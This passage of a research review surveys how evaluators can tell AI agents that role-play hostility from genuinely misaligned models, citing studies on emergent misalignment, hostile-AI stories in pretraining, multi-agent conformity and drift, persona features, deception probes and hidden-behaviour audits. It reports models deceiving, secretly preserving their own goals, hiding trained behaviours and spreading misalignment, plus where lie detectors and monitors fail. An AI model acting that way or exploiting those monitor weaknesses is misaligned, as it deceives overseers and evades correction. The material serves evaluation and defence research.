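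The results of later replications vary a good deal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The models gave misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of 1,344 attempts at questions outside their training subject. But *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on the same three kinds of advice, and only one was clearly affected, at 18% (±8 points). The researchers had mixed ordinary chat data into the training and concluded that it suppressed the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the hostility is uneven even in affected models.

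Only three of Wang and colleagues' 44 questions asked for opinions about humans, and more were about health, so these percentages are not rates of contempt for humans. Still, a model that answers a bored user's neutral question with malice shows the behavior the removal test is meant to detect. If a misaligned model does this 27% of the time, as in the replication, and a sound model does it 1% of the time, which is a guess, one such answer would have a likelihood ratio of 27 in favor of misalignment. But researchers made these models misaligned on purpose, and a model that became misaligned in some other way might give such answers less often.

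A disposition that survives changes of prompt can be easy to train away. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. It is also unclear what such training changes. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that it may give the Assistant a darker character, weaken the model's ability to keep its characters apart, or both. If the characters blur together, a villain requested in one prompt might affect other roles as well.

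Moltbook's own posts could become training data for later models. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 of them, at three training strengths, and did the same with an equal number of Reddit posts. The original model scored 93 out of 100 for alignment. From weakest to strongest training, the Moltbook versions scored 91, 80 and 93, and the Reddit versions scored 93, 75 and 87. The strongest Moltbook training did almost no damage and the margins of error are wide, although Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline. At the middle strength, the Reddit version scored lower than the Moltbook version, so the Moltbook version's drop isn't proof that agents' talk corrupts models.

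### Training on stories about hostile AI

Fine-tuning changes a finished model, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a model learns to behave badly from what people write about AI in its original training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. For one of these models, the documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and for the other, they showed AI systems behaving well.

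The researchers then gave each model situations it might face as an AI assistant and made it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. For example, the model could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly design it to preserve the model's own goals. The first column of results covers situations that also appeared in the synthetic documents, and the second covers situations that did not.

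| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

There is only modest evidence for the common worry that stories about evil AI make AI systems misaligned. Adding these stories raised misaligned choices by six points in the situations they described and had no effect elsewhere. Removing text about AI helped more, but the filter also removed neutral and friendly discussion, so the loss of hostile stories can't be assumed to explain all of the improvement. Stories about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect.

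All four models then went through the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. Afterwards, the model trained on extra hostile stories made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, but they found lasting increases in misaligned choices with some other ways of adding the hostile text. The benefit of the aligned stories lasted. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

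The experiment used multiple-choice questions and small models, with only one training run per version, so it doesn't show that a current model would post a manifesto because its training data included stories about HAL 9000. But it shows that training on text about AI can change what a model does when its prompt describes it only as an AI assistant, so an evaluator can't dismiss hostile talk just because it resembles science fiction.

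### Characters that are easy to evoke

Hostile or autonomy-seeking talk is evidence about the model if it continues after the character file is removed, and mostly evidence about the file if it stops. But some models, probably including Grok in July 2025, become hostile with very little encouragement. That tendency is a property of the model even if the hostility stops under a neutral prompt.

An evaluator can measure how little prompting it takes to make a model hostile by strengthening the prompt gradually. The first version might contain no character, the next only an account name such as "evil", the next an order to go viral, and the last a full description of a villain who hates humans. Suppose two models never write hostile posts under the neutral prompt and nearly always do with the full description, but the name alone makes one hostile in 40% of runs and the other in 1%. Both would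 pass the removal test, yet the first is much more likely to cause trouble on a forum.

Weak cues such as a suggestive name are common among agents whose owners want attention. Suppose 1% of a forum's agents had names like "evil", posted as often as the others and ran on the model more likely to produce hostile text in response to such names. Their hostile posts would make up 0.4% of the total, close to the 0.47% of Moltbook's posts that keyword counts classify as anti-human. The inputs are invented, so the match isn't evidence about Moltbook, but a small number of suggestive names could produce that much hostile talk even if no agent had a character file describing a villain.

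## Testing what group conversation adds

An agent whose character file doesn't describe a villain may still write something hostile after a day on a forum, because its input also includes other agents' posts. An evaluator can measure the effect of these posts by comparing what the model writes with and without them.

Conversation can change a model's behavior for several reasons. Each reply becomes part of the text the model continues, so a slight lean in one message can grow over many turns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes one possible mechanism, in which each model returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendency. Training on human ratings also tends to make models agreeable. Two copies of one model have the same leanings, so neither is likely to correct the other. On a forum, an extreme post can attract many replies,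 as the "evil" manifesto did, and so enter many agents' inputs.

Agents may also keep their objections to themselves. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model in which agents sometimes withhold dissent and come to hold the answers they have stated. Discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent less often than a critical rate:

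critical rate = γ ÷ (γ + a)

Here γ is the net rate at which agents move to the right answer, and a is the rate at which they adopt what they have said. If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, the critical rate is 40%. Real models gained more from discussion when the researchers told them not to hold back disagreement. Other agents' silence after a hostile post is therefore weak evidence that they agreed with it.

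### Drift towards bliss

The best-known case of drift is friendly. For its 2025 system card on Claude 4, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

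Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. Claude also entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated alignment tests, which gave it a set task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In one test, Claude began by planning a criminal network with hidden servers and laundered cryptocurrency, and ended by writing about a "gateless gate". Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Anthropic's Kyle Fish about the experiments, wrote that even conversations that started out adversarial ended this way.

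However, when Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. An experiment that forces two models to keep talking may therefore produce a state that they would rarely reach on a forum, where an agent can read a thread and leave.

Conversations between other models drift too, but not all toward the same state. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual state, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The researchers then made harmful requests with the conversation still in the model's input. The share of safe answers rose in every model that had room to improve, though only marginally in GPT-4.1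 nano. Not all of the change was an improvement, because Grok also refused about six times as many harmless requests as before.

Ko and Geiping found similar differences between models in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Copies of one model tended to end up in a characteristic style, whether the researchers had assigned them opposing sides or a neutral role. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Drift that recurs across topics and partners is evidence about the model. But Claude drifted towards gratitude, so an evaluator can't assume that agents left to talk will become hostile.

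### What happens to opinions in a group

Experiments on opinions show how much other agents can influence a model. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had agents choose between two opinions after seeing what the others supported. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) showed a model one opposing answer with an explanation. Agents had longer discussions in two other studies. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) used moral dilemmas, and *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) gave each agent a starting opinion.

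| Study | Models and group size | Length | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | Nine models, usually 50 copies | Many single choices, no memory | Support for each of two opinions, 100 pairs | Groups could stay with the opinion the model leaned against, on over 60% of pairs for Gemma 3 27B and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini |
| Laustsen and colleagues | Seven open-weight models, in pairs | One exchange | Shift towards the partner's answer, from 0 to 1 | Above 0.5 in most cases; the model became surer of its own answer in 7–15% of exchanges |
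| Keshmirian and colleagues | Six models, two or three copies | Six rounds | Approval of harm for the greater good, from 1 to 7 | Rose in all six models when the harm was direct; no significant change when it was indirect |
| *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* | Five models, ten agents | 20 rounds | Spread of opinions, with and without discussion | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agents converged; GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed apart |

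De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula described nearly all their results. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is

P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

where m is the group's current balance, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. β is the strength of the model's tendency to follow the majority, h is its own leaning, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

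Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If only 10% of the group hold that opinion, an agent picks it 6% of the time, so support falls further and the group stays with the majority opinion. If h is 0.5 instead, an agent facing the same majority picks the first opinion 23% of the time. This is more than 10%, so support grows and the group returns to the model's own leaning.

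Temporary pressure can therefore have a lasting effect on a group's opinion on some questions. 35 agents with fixed opinions changed the view of a group of 50 on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, and the group kept its new view after those agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

De Marzo and colleagues call these states "misaligned" only because the group has settled against the model's usual leaning, and the opinion pairs they tested included cats and dogs. The agents saw no arguments and had no record of their own earlier choices, so they had little except the majority's opinion to guide them. The experiment is good evidence of conformity, but it doesn't show that conversation on a forum could make well-aligned models contemptuous of humans.

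Models conform less when they can work out the answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models against unanimous groups. The six that solved the tasks most reliably conformed 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for Solomon Asch's human subjects in 1951. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. A model can't look up whether AI agents owe humans obedience, so it may be more likely to follow the group on that question, although the study didn't test this.

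The moral dilemmas are closer to what an evaluator fears. When the harm was direct, such as pushing one person to save five, the odds of a higher approval rating were about 1.8 times as high for models in groups as for models alone. But the groups also had six rounds to reconsider, so the extra reasoning may explain some of the difference.

Convergence is different from polarization, in which discussion makes a group's opinions more extreme. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) looked for polarization in 24 configurations and found a negligible average shift of −0.09 scale points. In the study of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two variants favoured polarization, but neither polarized any of the models tested. However, when *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) repeated an earlier echo-chamber experiment,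 agents that saw mostly like-minded neighbours did become more polarized. Polarization may therefore depend more on what a forum shows its agents than on conversation itself.

### Whether hostility spreads

The evidence that models respond to hostility is stronger than the evidence that they escalate by themselves. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), agents wrote few toxic replies until the researchers put toxic example posts in their prompts. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated a forum like Reddit. Comments were more toxic than opening posts, which made toxicity seem to rise as threads got deeper, but the researchers found no escalation among the comments themselves.

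Deliberate pressure has clearer effects. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one agent persuaded another, which had a human persona, to adopt more extreme beliefs, especially when those beliefs already suited the persona. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* that bad behaviour also spread between models in games that set self-interest against cooperation. Repeating a model's original instructions did not stop this and often made it worse, while occasionally stating its original traits worked better. A firmer system prompt therefore may not protect an agent on a hostile forum.

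### Running the comparison

To test a model, an evaluator should keep its instructions fixed and run it alone, with a copy of itself, with other models, and with a partner that posts scripted hostile messages. The evaluator asks the same questions at intervals in every setting and calculates how much the answers change per turn. Finally, the evaluator asks the questions again in a fresh context.

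The solo run should last as long as the conversations, because a model can drift even when it runs alone. Among the Claude Opus 5 agents in the opinion study, the median movement was 0.53 units with discussion and 0.22 without it. Agents without partners moved about 40% as far as those in discussion, so someone who looked only at the discussions would have wrongly attributed all of the movement to the group.

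A model can respond very differently to a copy of itself than to a different model. Laustsen and colleagues found that other models influenced OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 17–79% less than a copy of itself did, depending on the task, but influenced Llama 3.3 70B 13–27% more than a copy did. A test that uses only copies could therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of conversation on a forum with different models.

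The hostile partner needs a script because a live model might become less hostile or start expressing gratitude. Comparing the results with those from an equally long, friendly script would show how much of the change came from the hostility. In larger groups, the evaluator can also vary the number of hostile agents, as *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) did by raising the share of extremists from zero to about 10%.

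The radicalization study questioned its target every five turns. Putting the questions to a saved copy of the conversation is safer, because the answers then can't influence later turns. The score also needs to show which way the agents' views move. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) uses an index that runs from 0, when every agent is neutral, to 2, when every agent is at an extreme. A rise from 0.83 to 1.53 between the first and fifth rounds would average 0.175 per round. But the index treats strong agreement and strong disagreement alike, so devotion to humans and contempt for them would get the same score.

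Very long runs can also mislead. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) found that models replying to each other without instructions often became repetitive, so a long run may contain twenty repetitions of one hostile sentence without any steady rise in hostility.

The fresh context shows whether the change depends on the conversation. Talking does not alter a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so a blank session should return the model to its starting point. If the model is hostile in that session, it was probably hostile before the conversation began. But an OpenClaw agent can save notes or edit its own character file, so the evaluator should also start a new session with the agent's saved files. If the agent is hostile only in that second session, the conversation had a lasting effect on it, and restoring the old files should undo it.

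### How little a thousand agreeing agents add

Suppose 1,000 agents endorse a hostile post. This looks like overwhelming evidence, but the agents may have the same model, default files and thread in their inputs. Statisticians adjust for such overlap by calculating how many independent observations would be equally informative:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' answers, which is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if they always vary together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, but correlated answers share some error that averaging can't remove.

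With 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample is 1,000 ÷ 500.5, or about 2. It can never exceed 1/ρ, so a million agents would also give about 2. Ten agents give 1.8. In the earlier example, ten independent rants raised the probability of misalignment from 5% to about 15%. If ten rants count as only 1.8, the probability rises to about 6%. This calculation is rough because the formula is for averages, not likelihood ratios.

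Evidence from factual questions suggests that ρ may be high even across different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude, though in a small exploratory sample.

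These percentages concern mistakes about Colombian law rather than hostile posts, and they are not values of ρ. Even so, an evaluator who wants more evidence should vary the models, prompts and threads before adding more agents.

### A disposition or a property of the system

Deployed agents meet in groups, so their behaviour as a group matters most when deciding whether to close a forum. Friendly answers from each agent alone offer little reassurance. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, override them or create new ones, and that the effect doesn't change steadily with group size. A test with two copies may therefore be a poor guide to how a forum of thousands will behave.

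If a model is hostile alone and with every kind of partner, it has a disposition that its developer needs to correct wherever the model runs, including in agents that never visit a forum. If the hostility appears only in certain groups, it is a property of the system, which includes the mix of models, the feed and the agents' memories. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) separately measures how strongly one agent reacts to a change in its peers' values and how much a change in one agent alters the whole system's output. It found that the pattern of connections between agents had a strong influence. A forum's operator may be able to fix hostility that appears only in groups by changing the feed or ending long threads, much as Microsoft limited the length of Bing's chats.

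The two can overlap, because being easily persuaded is a disposition. Laustsen and colleagues found that persuasion depended more on the model being persuaded than on its partner. Gemma 3 27B gave consistent answers to 99.95% of the items in a sarcasm test when it worked alone, yet it was the easiest model to persuade. A developer could reasonably retrain such a model even if it had never started anything hostile. If agents do harm together, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the people responsible for them have to deal with the group whether or not any model was hostile alone.

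## Looking inside the model

An aligned model playing a villain and a model disposed to harm people could write the same manifesto. An evaluator with white-box access can also examine the models' internal activations and check whether those differ. Current methods are fairly good at detecting that a model is playing an unpleasant character, but much worse at showing whether the prompt or the training caused this.

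### Activations, directions and features

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of stages, called layers. Anyone who has the model's weights can record the activations while the model runs, although a single number rarely means much by itself.

A concept usually appears as a pattern across many of a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers call this pattern a direction, and a linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one. To build a probe, researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled, such as true and false statements, and fit a set of weights that gives one group high scores and the other low scores. They can then use the probe to score new text.

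Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can start from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. It compares answers that show the trait with answers that don't:

persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

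Suppose a model had only two activations. If its cruel answers average (5, 2) and its kind answers average (1, 2), the vector for cruelty is the difference, (4, 0). A new answer with activations (4, 7) scores 4 in this direction, close to the cruel average of 5. The second activation, 7, is unrelated to cruelty and might reflect the topic.

Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, as the model writes. If adding the cruelty vector makes the model cruel and subtracting it makes the model stop, the vector probably helps cause the cruelty. A probe's accuracy can't establish this, because the probe may track something that merely accompanies cruelty, such as swearing. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should claim to have found a cause only if they have intervened in this way and tested other explanations.

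Unlike probes and persona vectors, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose the concept in advance. It is a second network that learns to break the model's activations down into a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

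Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find out why training GPT-4o on bad advice had made it broadly malicious. The autoencoder split the activity of the model's middle layer into 2.1 million features. The researchers compared each feature's average activity before and after the training and picked out 1,000 that had become more active. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misalignment.

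The strongest of the ten, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o led to malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Its activation rose more after training in every misaligned model in this comparison than in any aligned one.

The feature is active in misaligned models, but it is also strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona, so it doesn't settle the evaluator's question. Steering with it produces answers in the style of what the researchers call "a comically evil character". Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire. These features indicate what sort of character is speaking, regardless of whether that character came from a prompt or from training.

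The overlap probably extends beyond GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that similar training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with a single feature made them misbehave in up to 62% of cases. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Misalignment produced by training therefore seems to draw on the same material as role-play.

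An evaluator would therefore learn very little from reading the feature while a model writes a manifesto. In an invented example, the feature is highly active in 95% of misaligned models writing a manifesto and in 90% of aligned models playing a villain. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, even lower than for the rant itself in the earlier example.

The same reading is much more informative under a neutral prompt, which gives a sound model no reason to play a villain. Wang and colleagues compared models on ordinary questions, which is partly why their comparison worked so well. The internal reading can also be more sensitive than the model's answers. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, though the model still scored zero for misalignment. Larger shares of bad examples eventually produced misaligned answers. The feature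 was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

However, Wang and colleagues knew what behaviour they were looking for and had a copy of the model from before the bad training. They note that this made their task easier than a realistic audit. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) relied on a similar comparison. It found that, in versions of Qwen2.5-14B, training examples that pushed the model further along an "evil" persona vector led to stronger expressions of evil. An evaluator investigating a forum agent may not have an earlier, sound version to compare it with.

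Misalignment may change a model's activations in a way that role-play would not. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* gave a misaligned version of Qwen3-235B prompts for many different characters. The model's activations varied along fewer dimensions than those of the original model or a version trained on harmless data, most clearly in the last layers. An aligned model asked to play a villain should still be able to keep its other characters distinct. This test is promising, but the internal evidence comes from one model that the researchers already knew was misaligned.

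### Measuring drift from the Assistant

A less specific approach is to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and then as the default Assistant. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of those averages from the average for the default Assistant. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, closely matches the main way the roles differ from one another, which was similar in all three models.

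The researchers then tracked the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings were among those that moved it furthest. Moltbook was full of such messages, so its agents probably drifted too, even those whose character files didn't describe a villain.

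Drift from the Assistant character makes harm more likely, but it isn't the same as harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role, asked it an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The further Qwen was from the Assistant after the first answer, the more often it complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon complied more often. Measuring an agent's position on the axis would therefore show that it had left its usual character, but not whether the new one was dangerous.

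A model's position along the axis depended mainly on the latest message and much less on its earlier position. This suggests that a hostile thread may move an agent only while the agent is reading it. Lu and colleagues could also stop the drift by raising the model's activations along the axis whenever they fell below a minimum. This cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. A developer could use the method on a forum agent without knowing why it had become hostile.

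The axis can miss misalignment that training has built into the default Assistant, because researchers calculate the axis from the model's own default behaviour. If that default were malicious, it would sit at the Assistant end of the axis and look normal. Comparing the model with an earlier version might reveal the change, but again the evaluator would need that version.

### Role-play compared with trained-in misalignment

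The closest thing to a direct comparison is *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which tested whether a model that speaks as Darwin, for example, comes to treat Darwin's mistakes as true. The study used false statements that 15 historical figures would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an ether. A linear probe trained on simple facts measured how close each statement was to what the model represents as true.

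The researchers induced the characters with prompts, with examples, and with two kinds of training. Role-play training used 300 answers in character. Deeper character training began from a written description of the person's worldview and included the model's reflections on itself in that character. For comparison, the researchers also made an emergently misaligned copy of the model. In another test, they presented false claims as if the model had made them, challenged it on those claims, and checked whether its later reasoning relied on them.

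| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

On the scale in the second column, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Role-play training and prompting changed what the model said but hardly changed what it represented as true. When challenged, the role-playing model often withdrew the claim while staying in character. The misaligned model stuck to its false claims much more, and more of them moved towards 1.

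This is good evidence that a model can play a character without adopting its beliefs. It also suggests a test that needs no white-box access. An evaluator could challenge a hostile agent's claims and check whether it relies on them in later work. An agent that says humans are a failure but drops the claim as soon as it is asked "Are you sure?" is more likely to be performing.

But a model can be strongly committed to its errors without being malicious. The model with the deeper character training defended its errors slightly more often than the misaligned one did, although its errors were only outdated science. That training also changed the direction representing truth more than emergent misalignment did. The similarity between the old and new directions was 0.40 after character training and 0.58 after emergent misalignment, where 1 would mean no change. An unusually deep change could therefore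 come from a harmless character.

The study's main characters were not villains either. No published study seems to directly compare a model told to play a villain with the same model after training has made it misaligned. The statements also differed. The role-play figures are for old beliefs about the world, while the +0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities and endorse the people responsible. Those statements moved more than the ones about AI dominating humans, which would have been closer to the Moltbook manifesto.

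The misaligned Llama model gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time. Gupta and colleagues got almost the same rate, 5.9%, from a smaller Llama model trained only on unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. The two rates are hard to compare because they come from different judging rules. Still, a result from one weakly misaligned model may not apply to a model with a settled goal.

### Deception probes and fiction

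Deception probes could help evaluate an agent that denies being hostile. An evaluator would ask it, under a neutral prompt, whether it wants to harm people, and the probe would indicate whether the answer was a lie. However, these probes often raise false alarms on fiction.

Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B on answers that contained falsehoods but weren't meant to fool anyone. The probes flagged 87–100% of answers when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of wrong answers or reciting an actor's lines. They wrongly flagged fewer than 36% of translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other 4%. The first was trained on stories in which a character has a reason to lie, and the second on instructions to be honest or dishonest.

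If a probe flags at least 87% of recited lines, a flag is almost worthless for telling a real lie from a recited line. Even if the probe caught every real lie, it would be at most about 1.15 times (1 ÷ 0.87) as likely to flag a real lie as a recited line. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also found that a standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. The probe sometimes also flagged a truthful answer, perhaps because the role, such as a company's spokesperson, seemed to call for a lie.

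Researchers usually get their examples of lies by telling a model to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the model may treat this as fiction and not intend to mislead anyone. If so, a probe trained on these examples has learned to detect acting, and its success rate on similar examples is weak evidence of whether it would catch a model that was really deceiving someone.

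von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight existing probes with 15 characters who hold false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a Party member from *1984*. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B when the true answers came from the normal Assistant and the false ones from the characters.

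That test was too easy, since a probe could pass by recognising the character's prompt. The researchers therefore put the true answers under the same prompt as the false ones. One probe reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?" Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning that it usually rated true answers as more likely to be lies than false ones. Many of the probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions or was likely in context. A new probe, whose training examples included correct answers that broke instructions, scored 0.98 in both versions of the test.

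Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the Assistant's normal belief as a lie, even if the character believes it. Gupta and colleagues would count flagging such a statement as a false alarm. The first definition may be more useful for judging hostile talk. If an agent's claims register as false by the Assistant's own standards, the agent is probably performing, and if they register as true, the evaluator has more reason to worry. But the new probe was trained on facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols, so it may not work on claims like "We are the new gods" or on threats, which are neither true nor false.

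These results also raise doubts about the historical study. One of the eight probes, like the probe in that study, was trained on plain factual statements without a chat format. On the same Llama model, it scored only 0.61 when the true and false answers shared a prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues tested their probe on statements in a chat format. It separated true from false well in a late layer but no better than chance in some earlier ones, so the choice of layer may explain the difference. They also placed the statements in the user's message, so the model was reading the claims rather than making them.

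A probe that scores well on one model may not score well on another. The existing probes often failed worse on two Gemma models than on Llama. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on three tests designed to catch false cues, but scored 0.17 when the characters' true and false answers appeared in the same prompt. The new probe scored at least 0.90 on all three models, but the researchers had to train it separately for each one.

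### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has a harder task than one checking for deception. To practise it, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim or habit and ask others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 such models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked.

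The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with a model, use one extra tool and then make ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a second AI wrote many opening passages, and the model with the hidden behaviour continued them as plain text, without the usual chat format.

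White-box tools helped less. In models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference when the models had learned from examples of the behaviour. Steering a model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall. Sometimes a tool revealed relevant evidence, but the auditing agent couldn't separate it from the noise or didn't understand what it meant.

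These success rates depend heavily on how the researchers made the test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model stated its planted bias and how often an auditor without white-box tools discovered it. The models in *AuditBench* are also role-playing in a sense. Their makers trained them to play a fictitious AI called PRISM-4, and the system prompt during the audit identified them as PRISM-4.

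A model that became misaligned by accident could be easier or harder to catch than one made misaligned on purpose. Short, narrow training may leave a clear trace in the activations, as Wang and colleagues suggest it did in GPT-4o. An aim that developed over months of varied training might leave a more diffuse trace. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A hidden behaviour that shows up in several different tests deserves attention even if no probe detects it.

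### Who could run the tests

People who read Moltbook could see only the text of posts, usually from unknown models, so they could not measure a persona vector or any other internal signal in the model that wrote a post.

Researchers could feed an agent's text to a different model and read that model's activations instead of the agent's own. *AgentDecept* (2026) did this with records of Gemini agents, using GLM-4.7-Flash as the reader. A probe for falsification caught 56.8% of the records that contained it, at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns. When the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, so a long record is more likely to contain a false alarm. If one flagged turn were enough to flag a record and the errors were independent, the 2% threshold would flag about 45% of honest 30-turn records.

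This method may be useful for finding falsified work, because the evidence is often in the record. But it can't show whether a manifesto was a performance. GLM's activations would reflect how GLM processes the text, and they would probably represent a villain's speech as villainous regardless of who wrote it or why.

Replaying the text through the model that wrote it is much better. The same weights and input produce essentially the same activations, so nobody needs to have saved them. As with the tests of character files, the evaluator needs the exact model version and its full input. Replaying also requires everything the model wrote, including any private reasoning.

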